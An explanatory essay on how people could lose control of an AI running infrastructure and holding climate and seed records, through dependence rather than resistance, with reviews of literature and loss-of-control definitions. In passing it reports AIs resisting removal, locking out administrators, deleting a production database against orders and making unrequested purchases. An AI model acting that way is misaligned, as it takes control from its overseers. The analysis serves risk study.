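# Losing control of an AI that runs infrastructure and holds climate, seed-bank and navigation data

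## The scenario and the argument in five steps

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Much of the writing on the subject concerns an AI that resists its operators, for example by hiding what it does or disabling its off switch. People can also lose control without any resistance from the AI. Societies hand essential services and the records they run on to AI systems, and after some years they cannot switch the systems off without serious harm. The off switch still works, but people have a strong reason not to use it, and that reason grows stronger the longer they wait.

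An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that someone wrote out. An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, sending commands to other software or to equipment. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The argument mostly concerns agents, because a model that only answers questions cannot open a valve itself. However, an operator who always follows a model's advice gives it nearly as much control.

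### The scenario

Suppose that for fifteen years one AI has made the operating decisions for a large part of the world's essential services and kept the records they depend on. It matches the output of power stations to demand, minute by minute. It controls the pumps and treatment doses in city water supplies, schedules freight trains and port berths, and routes telephone and data traffic around faults. These services are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure quickly harms many people.

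The same AI keeps the world's climate record, including measurements of temperature, rainfall, sea level and ice, and the corrections that make readings from different instruments comparable. It also keeps the only full catalogue of the world's seed banks, which preserve seed from crops and wild plants in cold storage. The catalogue lists which vault holds each sample, where collectors found it and whether it still germinates. The AI also keeps navigation data, including the satellite orbits and clock corrections that receivers need to calculate their position, and the charts that ships and aircraft navigate by.

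Now someone switches the AI off. The grid loses its balancing within minutes, and few people remember how to balance it by hand. Pumps stop or keep running at their last settings. Satellite positions grow less accurate as the corrections age. Losing the climate and seed records causes harm more slowly, with no immediate deaths. The seeds are still in cold storage, but their packets are labelled only with numbers, and the curators no longer have the catalogue that identifies them. Plant breeders looking for a drought-tolerant wheat, or engineers deciding how high to build a dam, discover months later what they have lost.

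This is a thought experiment, and no such single system is known to exist. Grid operators, water companies, weather services, seed banks and the operators of navigation satellites are separate bodies with their own computers and staff, and real AI systems hold only parts of the role. Putting everything into one AI makes the argument easier to follow, but it also favors the argument's conclusion. A society with forty separate systems might be able to stop one and keep the other thirty-nine. But if the forty depended on one another, or all ran on the same underlying model, the separation would offer less protection than it appeared to. For any real system, the useful questions are how much of the role it holds and what could take over if it stopped.

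### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Delegation: people give an AI the work of running essential services because it does the work better than they do, or more cheaply.
2. Dependence: after a time, stopping the AI would cause serious harm, because nothing adequate could take over in time.
3. Reluctance to stop: those in charge therefore leave the AI running, even when it errs.
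4. Entrenchment: stopping gets harder with time, as skills, staff and other systems adapt to the AI.
5. Catastrophe: severe and lasting harm can follow, either from what the AI does while nobody dares to stop it or from a stop that comes too late to be safe.

Dependence and entrenchment are empirical claims. Engineers could test both by running a service on its fallback (the people, equipment or other system that carries it while the main system is off), measuring how much the fallback delivers, and repeating the drill some years later. Catastrophe is also an empirical claim, but engineers would not deliberately cause one, so the evidence has to come from smaller failures. Reluctance to stop is a claim about how people decide, and it could be false even where the first two premises are true. A government might accept a week of blackouts to be rid of a system it no longer trusted. Delegation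 is only partly empirical. Engineers can measure whether an AI runs a grid more cheaply, but people choose whether to hand the grid over for that reason and whether to close the old control room afterwards.

The "therefore" in the third premise depends on the assumption that those in charge compare the harm of letting the AI run a little longer with the harm of a shutdown. On almost any given day the first is smaller, so leaving the AI on looks reasonable. The daily errors may eventually add up to more harm than a shutdown would have done at the start. But if the fourth premise holds, a shutdown would by then do more harm too, so the third and fourth premises reinforce each other.

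The conclusion depends on all five steps, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gave each step a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier steps hold, would give all five together a probability of about 0.33. These numbers are only an illustration, and a single probability for each step hides the fact that the steps can be true to different degrees. Still, the calculation shows why a reader can find every step plausible and doubt the conclusion. That reader could also worry a good deal, since a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would be enormous.

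None of the premises requires the AI to be misaligned. The errors in the third premise could come from a software fault, or from an aim that suited the conditions of one decade but not the next. Misalignment would make matters worse, because the errors would then push steadily in one direction and the AI might conceal them.

### From Butler to Joy

Most of these steps were in print long before anyone could have built the system. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have destroyed their more advanced machines. A treatise called the "Book of the Machines" set off the revolution some five hundred years before the narrator's visit, and the civil war that followed is said to have halved the population. Butler had first tried out the theme in 1863 in "Darwin among the Machines", an article for a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand.

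The treatise describes dependence and entrenchment in answering the objection that machines are servants, and that people will discard any machine that stops being useful. It says that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". If people lost every machine at one moment, along with all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food, it argues, they would be extinct in six weeks. It concludes that complete destruction is out of the question, but that people should destroy as many machines as they can do without, and soon, because delay will make the suffering worse.

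The treatise also describes reluctance to stop, in a passage about free will. A train driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but "he can only please to do so at certain points" that other people have fixed for him. Butler was writing satire rather than a considered forecast, but the treatise shows that the argument does not depend on computers. It also contains an odd counterexample to the third premise, since the Erewhonians did stop their machines, through a dreadful war that both sides fought with the best machinery available.

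*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a later stage, in which a society has left it too late to regain control. People live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, light, music and conversation. The people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion of it. An air-ship service that hardly anyone wants still runs because "it was easier to keep it up than to stop it". The authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects except a few lecturers. In the terms used above, the authorities have removed a fallback because it was seldom used.

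Then small things go wrong. The music develops a sighing noise, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water begins to smell. People complain at first, then get used to it. When the beds fail to appear, the repair committee admits that the repair apparatus needs repair. Someone proposes that the inhabitants of Sumatra learn how the central power station works, but the station is in France. The communication system fails without warning, then the light and air fail too, and dying people in the tunnels shout for respirators.

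Forster's Machine is not hostile, and no one in the story has to decide whether to switch it off. It fails by itself, so the story illustrates dependence and entrenchment far better than reluctance to shut a system down. The catastrophe is also limited, because some people have survived on the surface. A story can show only that the steps are consistent with each other, not how likely they are.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the question into science. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) disagreed with people who laughed at Butler because they believed a machine can only do what its makers put into it. Checkers programs were already beating the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours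 of practice. He argued that people could in principle come to understand such a machine, but might do so only long after it had finished its task, when it would be too late for their criticism to be useful.

Wiener's worry about the off switch is therefore different from the one in the five premises. In the scenario above, operators know they might want to stop the AI but hesitate because of the harm a shutdown would do. Wiener's operators would willingly accept that harm, but when a machine works faster than they can follow, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense the position of his body. A real control room could have both problems, since staff who no longer do the work also lose the ability to notice when it is done badly.

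Wiener also gave an early account of what people now call misalignment. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He wrote that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

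The version of the argument that reached the most people was written by Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had found the passage, which is on dependence, in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski had been an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he withdrew to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs, and he threatened to kill more unless newspapers printed his essay against industrial society. The Washington Post (1995) printed it on the FBI's advice. Members of his family recognised the style of argument, and the police arrested him.

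The passage supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on these machines, rather than hand over power deliberately or have the machines seize it. People would let machines make more and more decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results", until the decisions that keep society running became too complex for human beings to make. The machines would then be in effective control, and turning them off "would amount to suicide". He also considered the possibility that people would keep control, in which case a tiny elite would hold it. The scenario in which machines gain control includes, in order, delegation, dependence, reluctance to stop and a form of entrenchment. It does not describe the harm that would follow; Kaczynski held only that no one could guess how such machines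 would behave.

Kaczynski's remedy was to bring down industrial society and accept the consequences. The five premises don't support that, because the remedy would inflict the harm described in the second premise on a society that already depends on its machines. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen also points out in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) that Kaczynski counted the harms of technology but left out its benefits, such as a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen rejects the theory as a whole but thinks some of the worries about technological development deserve serious attention. The drift into dependence can be judged separately from the man who described it, as Joy evidently thought.

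Joy wanted researchers to give up certain lines of work altogether, which he called relinquishment. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. If Kurzweil was right, refusing to build such systems is not a realistic way to avoid the argument's conclusion, and the steps after delegation matter more.

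### The argument in current writing on AI risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the argument a modern form. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote it for a general audience in 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety. In an appendix, they consider whether people could simply shut down an AI that became dangerous, since people program AIs in the first place. They think it is more complicated than that, for several reasons. A catastrophe might unfold too fast for anyone to react. Users with a stake in an AI might fight to keep it; nobody has managed to shut down Bitcoin, for example. Malicious owners would not cooperate, some people might come to regard switching off an AI as a kind of killing, and an AI might develop a drive to preserve itself. Being able to switch off one AI also would not let people stop AI development as a whole.

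The paper suggests that AIs might come to run energy grids or hold large amounts of tacit knowledge (know-how that nobody has written down), and either would make them hard to replace. As reliance grows, people may choose to hand over more tasks, until they lack the skill and knowledge to do the work themselves. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the delegation to competition, since a company that keeps people in the job risks losing to one that does not. Competition strengthens the delegation premise because it gives firms a reason to delegate even when they can see where delegating leads.

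Hendrycks and colleagues support the paragraph on dependence with an analogy to the internet, which has become essential and has no simple off switch. The analogy is fair for dependence but weak for danger, since the internet is not one system making decisions. Their conclusion that shutting such AIs down could become "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible" covers both a switch that no longer works and a working switch that nobody can bear to use. The five premises require only the second. In answer to a later question, Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same point about power, saying that AIs could gain it because people cede it, even if the AIs never seek it.

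## What loss of control means when the off switch still works

An operator who could switch an AI off but does not dare to do so has control in some senses but not others. "Control" can mean the legal right to order a shutdown, which may come from ownership, a contract or a statute. It can mean the technical means to carry out the order, such as a circuit breaker, an administrator's password or physical access to the computers. It can also mean the practical ability to stop the system without causing more harm than people could bear.

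Someone can have the right to shut down a system without the means, or the means without the right. A regulator may have the right to close a plant but no engineer who knows how, while an intruder with a stolen password has the means but no right. In the scenario where a single AI runs essential services, the government has both but lacks the practical ability. The five-step argument concerns this practical ability, so its definition of loss of control must take into account the harm that stopping the AI would cause.

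### Three definitions with wide backing

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from publicly available information, called the term "poorly defined to date". On a loose reading, even a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards would count. Three documents based on broad consultations come closest to a standard definition, but they differ on whether people who have lost control can get it back.

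The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review backed by 29 national governments, defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". That wording also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute published after a meeting of more than 100 scientists, developers and officials.

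The European Union's definition of loss of control comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's definition covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about recovery. Read literally, it applies even if people lose that ability on Monday and recover it on Tuesday, whereas the other two definitions do not.

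None of the three definitions exactly fits a switch that nobody dares use. Whether the Code's definition applies depends on what "ability" means, and the sources of risk it lists, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, are all traits or actions of the AI, while dependence is a condition of the society around it. The Singapore definition expressly includes passively ceding control as well as an AI actively undermining it. However, its condition about a "clear path" is hard to apply, because in this scenario there is a clear path back to control, which is to press the switch, even though people would suffer as a result.

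"Extremely costly" fits the argument much better. Yet the Safety Report's chapter covers only active loss of control, and a footnote excludes the passive kind, in which society relies too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions. The chapter names three conditions for active loss of control: the AI can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The scenario requires only the third condition, since the AI runs critical infrastructure with permission to act.

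Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's wording but adds dependence back in. It treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as separate classes, and divides the costly class into adversarial cases, where an AI works against its operators, and accidental ones. The accidental cases include those where people have relied on AI systems so long that they have lost survival skills or control over infrastructure, and those where people cannot collectively decide to shut the systems off.

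For accidental cases he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market. These suit a runaway interaction between AI systems, which ends when the connection between them breaks, but they work less well when people depend on a system. A stock market can close for an hour without much harm, but a breaker that cut off the only system able to run a city's water would cause the harm that made people reluctant to stop it.

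### Apollo Research's scale

A yes-or-no definition of loss of control captures differences of degree poorly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a scale in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They feared that a vague term would lead people to raise false alarms over small incidents and miss early signs of serious ones.

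They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions in governance documents. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

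score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1 scores 0, and damage of $550 trillion, which stands for an existential catastrophe, scores 100.

Two lines on the chart separate three degrees:

- **Deviation** is harm below about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale, that people can easily contain. Stix and colleagues took this line from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation.
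- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. The mildest caused about $30 billion in damage and scored 71. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not include Deviation, since nobody in the literature describes a concrete loss of control that small. The scenarios are some evidence of how people use the term, but people who write scenarios have a reason to choose dramatic ones.

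Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same damage estimate for both axes of their scale, which they considered close enough for these scenarios. Every point therefore has the same score on both axes, and the chart cannot show a case that is high on one and low on the other, such as an entrenched AI that does modest harm each day but would be too disruptive to remove. They also left human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature". This is understandable, since their method needed outcomes with a price, but it excluded much of the writing closest to this argument, including work on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of society's work. The fact that only 12 scenarios qualified therefore doesn't show that dependence is unimportant.

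Elsewhere in the report, Stix and colleagues describe something closer to the five premises, a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a plain malfunction, and they think a malfunction might still happen even if researchers solved alignment. They also call loss of control a creeping problem, because it may be hard to identify the moment it happened.

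### Losing control without an AI gaining it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and achieve them reliably. The goals cannot be certain to come about anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it. Control therefore depends on whether people achieve their goals, which may or may not involve commanding a machine. They give the example of a farmer with a splendid harvest who will still be hungry without knowing how to cook.

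They think control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs their plans, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. And the goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. An AI can damage any of these without holding any power itself. If a water company's staff lose their skills after years of relying on an AI, the company is less able to deal with a burst main and has lost some control.

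Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. While the AI works, people reliably get water and power, so at that level they are in control. But they cannot reliably get them without this AI, so they have lost control over how they are supplied. If they want to change how the AI divides scarce water between farms and cities, and cannot, they have also lost the ability to reset a goal.

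This definition is very broad, however. A flood or a strike can also stop people from reaching their goals, and Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Their account explains how people lose control through dependence, but a government would need something like Apollo's thresholds to tell a crisis from an ordinary disruption.

### Dependence among the obstacles to stopping

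Dependence is one of several things that can make a system hard to stop. A list from 2023, written to answer British officials who had asked whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI, has six:

1. Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react.
2. Imperceptibility: people do not notice its power, or its harmful aims, until too late.
3. Robustness: it has backups and no single point of failure.
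4. Dependence: stopping it would damage other things that people value.
5. Defence: it has weapons, hacking ability, persuasive power or legal protection, which it can use or hold in reserve as a deterrent.
6. Expansionism: it copies itself or grows, so that people must stop it in many places.

Any one of these properties, if strong enough, can make a system very hard to stop. Rapidity and imperceptibility leave people in the position of Wiener's operators, who do not know in time that they should act. Robustness and expansionism defeat the technical means of stopping it. With dependence, people still have the knowledge and equipment to stop the system, and only the harm that stopping it would cause holds them back. Defence can have the same effect when it serves as a deterrent, but then the AI or its owner threatens the harm, whereas dependence requires no threat.

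Dependence also makes it less clear who would unplug the system, because its users have a stake in keeping it.

Safety engineers have reached the same distinction in a different way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method used in safety-critical industries. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding how that could happen. The analyst draws a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives information back, then asks how a command could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is not needed, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.

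Barrett and colleagues used a simple control loop in which humans control a process that includes an AI. One cause they list on the human side is that the controllers recognise they should take the AI offline or restrict it, but are unwilling to because of some dependency on it. The dependency may be economic, as when a firm's revenue relies on the AI, or operational, as when critical infrastructure does. It may also be political, when powerful investors resist limits, or psychological, when managers have staked their reputations on the project. The paper lists an AI that ignores or evades commands separately, as a fault in the process, and a better off switch would help only with that fault.

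Barrett and colleagues analyse what could go wrong but give no data on how often it does, and they call their table of causes preliminary. Their analysis still supports treating reluctance to stop as a failure of control in the engineer's sense, where the controller is part of the system and can fail like any other part. They also draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that control often decays for years before anything goes wrong, for example because a lack of accidents makes an organisation complacent. People can therefore lose control of a system while it is still working well.

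### Four cases

The three senses of control give different answers in different situations.

| Case | Right to stop it | Technical means | Bearable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch nobody dares use | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI that disobeys | Yes | Sometimes | Usually, if little depends on it |
| A vendor that refuses its customer | Depends on the contract | Vendor yes, customer perhaps not | Depends on the customer's alternatives |
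| A local service lost while the state remains in control | Yes | State yes, town no | State yes, town no |

The argument concerns an AI that people could switch off but don't dare to. The Safety Report's phrase "extremely costly" covers this case if an AI that nobody will stop counts as "outside of anyone's control". On Chin and colleagues' account, people have lost control of one goal but kept control of others. On Apollo's scale, the case could be Bounded if the AI is doing great damage. If the AI is doing little damage, the case barely counts on that scale, however harmful it would be to stop the AI.

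Stix and colleagues mention two cases of disobedience: a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Both fit the literal wording of the EU Code, since people could not reliably direct the AI. Both were easy to contain, so Stix and colleagues class them as Deviation, and the other two definitions exclude them. Disobedience can be far worse in hypothetical scenarios. In one that they class as Bounded, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal while hospitals and ports nearly stop working. The hospitals might fare no better if the AI gave up control immediately but nobody else could run the systems.

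Suppose next that a water company rents an AI and asks the vendor to change how the AI rations water in a drought, and the vendor refuses. The company may be unable to direct, correct or replace the system its customers depend on for water. Neither the Safety Report's definition of loss of control nor the Singapore definition covers this case, because the vendor still controls the AI. On Chin and colleagues' account, the company has lost control but the vendor has not.

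In the last case, a town can no longer run its water plant without an AI, and the AI fails. The national government sends engineers and tankers and restores the supply within days. Only the town lost control. Under the Safety Report and Singapore definitions this is not loss of control, because there was a clear and affordable way to regain it. That would change if a thousand towns used the same AI and it failed in all of them at once, since there would not be enough engineers or tankers. Whether control is recoverable can therefore depend on the scale of the failure, even when each local failure is small.

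### Whether an expensive choice is still a choice

A critic could accept all this and still object to calling it "loss of control." A government that leaves an AI running because a shutdown would be worse has made a decision, and it gets the result it prefers. Countries would refuse to live without electricity, but that doesn't mean they have lost control of it. On this view, "dependence" is the accurate word, and "loss of control" is an exaggeration that will make people stop listening.

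People who depend on an AI lose control of it when they can no longer direct or correct it while it runs, so that stopping it is the only remedy left, and they cannot bear the consequences of stopping it. Dependence alone is not loss of control. Electricity is a good comparison, because people who would never switch off the whole grid can still repair a line, close one power station or change the rules for the rest. A pilot over the ocean would not switch off the engines either, but she can steer.

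Loss of control also means having no clear way to regain the ability to stop the AI. A government that cannot stop the AI this year is in a bad position but can recover if it can train crews and build a fallback within three years at a cost it will pay. It has no clear way to recover if the skills have gone, nobody makes the older equipment, and no agency has the budget or the mandate to start again.

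Within those limits, a deliberate choice to leave the AI on does not prove that people still control it. In an example that goes back to Aristotle, a captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm. He does so deliberately, but it would be strange to say that he was in control of what happened to the cargo. The objection also assumes that there is only one decision-maker. In Gruetzemacher's case of people who cannot collectively decide, a grid operator, a ministry and a supplier might each prefer to replace the AI but refuse to go first, so the AI stays on although none of them wanted it to.

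The critic is right that "bearable" is a judgement. Two governments facing identical losses could disagree about whether they had lost control, because one would accept a month of blackouts and the other would not. Anyone who claims that a system is out of control in this sense should therefore state what losses stopping it would cause and how long it would take to restore full service without it. Others can then judge whether they would find that bearable.

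## Climate and seed-bank records: what it means for an AI to hold them

How much people would lose by switching off an AI depends partly on what the AI does with the data it holds, and "holding" data can mean several things. A company that stores a weather service's files holds them, and so, in a sense, does the only engineer who understands the file format. An AI in the scenario might have any of four powers over the records:

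- Sole custody: the AI keeps the only copy, so losing the AI means losing the data.
- Alteration: the AI can correct, delete or add records.
- Sole interpretation: only the AI can make sense of the records, even if other people have copies.
- Real-time action: the AI acts on data as they arrive, for example by issuing a storm warning.

An outside copy of an archive ends the AI's sole custody but not its other powers. People cannot use even a complete copy if only the AI can tell which instrument produced each number, and they cannot issue tomorrow's storm warning from a copy made last week.

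Copies give only partial protection against alteration. An offline copy preserves the records as they were when someone made it, but many working copies refresh themselves from a master file, so a mistake in the master reaches all of them at the next refresh. An AI that removes faulty readings and corrects the rest could spread errors this way without anyone noticing. Suppose its adjustment for the ageing of ocean thermometers adds an error of 0.01°C each year. No single reading would look odd, but after ten years the error would be 0.1°C, about half of the world's recent warming per decade. Even if the archive kept every earlier version, that would help only if somebody suspected an error and had independent readings to compare. Switching the AI off would prevent further errors but would not correct the existing ones.

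### Who keeps the climate record

No single body keeps the world's climate record. National weather services run most of the thermometers, rain gauges and weather balloons, and exchange readings through the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency. Several large archives collect the results. One of the most important is the National Centers for Environmental Information (NCEI) in Asheville, North Carolina, part of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The NCEI archive held more than 65 petabytes (65 million gigabytes), according to WHQR's *World's largest environmental data center remains offline after Helene* (2024).

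If the only temperature reading from a village on a certain day in 1962 is lost, nobody can take it again. Tree rings and ice cores preserve some evidence of past temperatures, but usually only by season or year.

The readings also need corrections before anyone can compare them. When a weather service moves a station from a city roof to a cooler airfield, the thermometer shows a drop that has nothing to do with the climate. Climatologists find such jumps by comparing a station with its neighbours, and then adjust the series. The climate record therefore includes notes on how people took the readings. Someone who had only the numbers could not always tell a change in the weather from a change of thermometer. If an AI made all the corrections and nobody else knew how, it could become the only one able to interpret an archive that is open to everybody.

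Archives have lost original readings before. In 2009, the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which compiles one of the main global temperature records, acknowledged that in the 1980s, when storage was scarce, it had kept only the adjusted data for some stations. The loss did little scientific damage because weather services and other archives still held most of the raw readings.

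Automatic cleaning has also hidden a real change. In the early 1980s the software that processed ozone measurements from NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite flagged very low values over Antarctica as unreliable. British scientists using a ground instrument at Halley Bay announced the ozone hole in 1985. NASA had kept the flagged measurements and used them to confirm the finding and map the hole. The error came to light because a separate team had its own instrument, and people could correct it because the original data still existed. An AI that both cleaned the record and discarded the rejected data would have removed the second safeguard.

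Many researchers work from a reanalysis, a complete reconstruction of past weather, instead of the scattered readings. The most widely used is ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces for the European Union's Copernicus programme. It covers the globe hour by hour from 1940, in cells about 31 kilometres across. To make it, ECMWF runs a physics-based weather model forward a few hours from its best estimate of the atmosphere, compares the result with the readings from those hours, and shifts the estimate towards the readings, giving more weight to the reliable ones. It then repeats the process for the next period. This method, data assimilation, produces a value even for places where nobody measured anything. ECMWF could make ERA5 again from the stored readings with a great deal of computing, but nobody could recover all the readings from ERA5. NASA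 and Japan's weather agency produce their own reanalyses, which makes an error in any one of them easier to notice.

AI can already fill gaps in the climate record. In 2020, Kadow and colleagues took a type of neural network designed to repair damaged photographs and trained it on reanalysis data and climate simulations. They used it to fill the large blank areas in the early years of a global temperature record, and it reconstructed the pattern of an El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) from July 1877. This is useful as long as every filled-in value is marked to distinguish it from measured ones. If a later archive dropped the marks, scientists could end up testing climate models against numbers that partly came from climate models.

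### A flood in Asheville and the removals of 2025

In late September 2024 the remains of Hurricane Helene flooded Asheville and cut off the data centre. WHQR reported on 11 October that the centre was still offline, in its longest outage, and that catching up on incoming data would probably take weeks. NCEI (2024) confirmed on 17 October that its holdings were safe, including the paper and film records. NOAA (2024) announced that by 29 October all the centre's systems were back online and staff had recovered more than 80% of the data from the outage. They expected to spend several months on the rest and to lose very little.

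This outage is about as close as anyone has come to switching off a major climate archive. For a month, researchers and businesses had to wait or look elsewhere, and some climate products came out late, but the lasting harm appears to have been small. Weather forecasts continued because they come from other NOAA centres. Staff could recover the missing data only because others upstream had kept it, which they might not have done if the outage had lasted a year. The archive's paper and film also survived. If a flood had destroyed them, anything that nobody had copied would have been lost permanently.

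The following year, NOAA chose to discontinue some of its climate products. In May 2025 it announced that it would stop updating its list of weather disasters that each caused at least a billion dollars of damage. Past reports, which cover 1980 to 2024, would stay in the archive, according to NOAA's *Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2025). NCEI (2025) listed this among three products it dropped in a single quarter, along with a set of satellite data on hurricanes and a long record of cloud properties. Existing data from all three remained open.

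The government also closed Climate.gov, a site that explained NOAA's climate research to the public. That summer the National Climate Assessments, which Congress requires every four years, went offline. In December 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency removed at least 80 web pages about climate change, according to Grist's *The plan to make climate science harder to erase*.

Former NOAA employees rebuilt the closed site as Climate.us, which opened in June 2026. NPR's *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (2026) reports that they raised about $280,000 from the public and recruited about 80 volunteer scientists to check the content. Copying the data was fairly easy because it was public. The technical work was harder and included a new search system to replace one that would have cost too much. A later grant will fund the project until at least February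 2027. When Truthout's *Fired Federal Employees Are Bringing Climate Change Info Back to the People* appeared, the team was still trying to get access to a few data sets that the government had removed early.

Most of the underlying data was still on government servers in 2026, but Rebecca Lindsey, who leads Climate.us, told NPR that it was difficult to find. The removals therefore damaged people's ability to interpret the data more than the data itself. Expertise also mattered for the disaster list, which the non-profit Climate Central was able to resume in October 2025 largely because it had hired the scientist who ran the list at NOAA.

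Volunteers can do much less for a record that depends on instruments. They can copy the existing cloud record, but the copy stops growing when the source stops, and a group with $280,000 cannot launch a satellite to continue it.

No AI made these decisions, but they show what an authority can do when it controls the master copy, the staff and the website. An AI with the same powers could do the same by mistake. Janice Lachance, who heads the American Geophysical Union, an association of Earth and space scientists, told Grist that the episode had revealed "too much control in very few hands".

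### AI weather models

AI is used much more for forecasting than for keeping the archive. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and published in 2023, is typical of the first successful models. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It repeats this on its own predictions, taking 40 steps to produce a ten-day forecast. This takes about a minute on one specialised chip, whereas a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. In tests on weather after 2017, GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers compared.

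These models depend on the conventional system in two ways. Most of them were trained on ERA5, so a systematic error in it can pass into all of those models, even ones from rival companies, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. They also need a complete picture of the current atmosphere as a starting point, which weather services normally produce by data assimilation with a physics-based model. Switching off the physics-based system would therefore stop most AI forecasts too, but the physics-based forecast would keep running without the AI.

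Weather services use AI models in their daily forecasting. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, alongside its physics-based model. In December 2025, NOAA introduced a version of GraphCast adapted with its own data. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used AI models since June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind, but they still write the official forecast themselves.

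Hurricane forecasts guide action in real time, or close to it, because officials use them to order evacuations. A forecaster who lost the AI models in the middle of a storm would still have the physics-based models, but the guidance would be somewhat worse, perhaps with a day or so less warning on some storms. The fallback capacity is therefore high, though it would fall if weather services retired the physics-based forecasts to save money. Data assimilation gives them a reason to keep at least a short-range physics-based model, but that reason may weaken. Aardvark Weather, a research model published in *Nature* in 2025, produces forecasts directly from observations without running a physics-based model, although its developers still used ERA5 to train it.

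### How the seed vault works

An AI could hold a seed bank's catalogue and run its cold store, but it cannot hold the seeds themselves as it can hold a temperature series. Specialists call seed banks for crops genebanks. The latest United Nations survey counted almost 6 million samples in more than 867 genebanks, according to *New FAO Report Checks Up on the Health of Crop Diversity Conservation* (2025) by the Crop Trust, an international organisation that raises money for crop collections.

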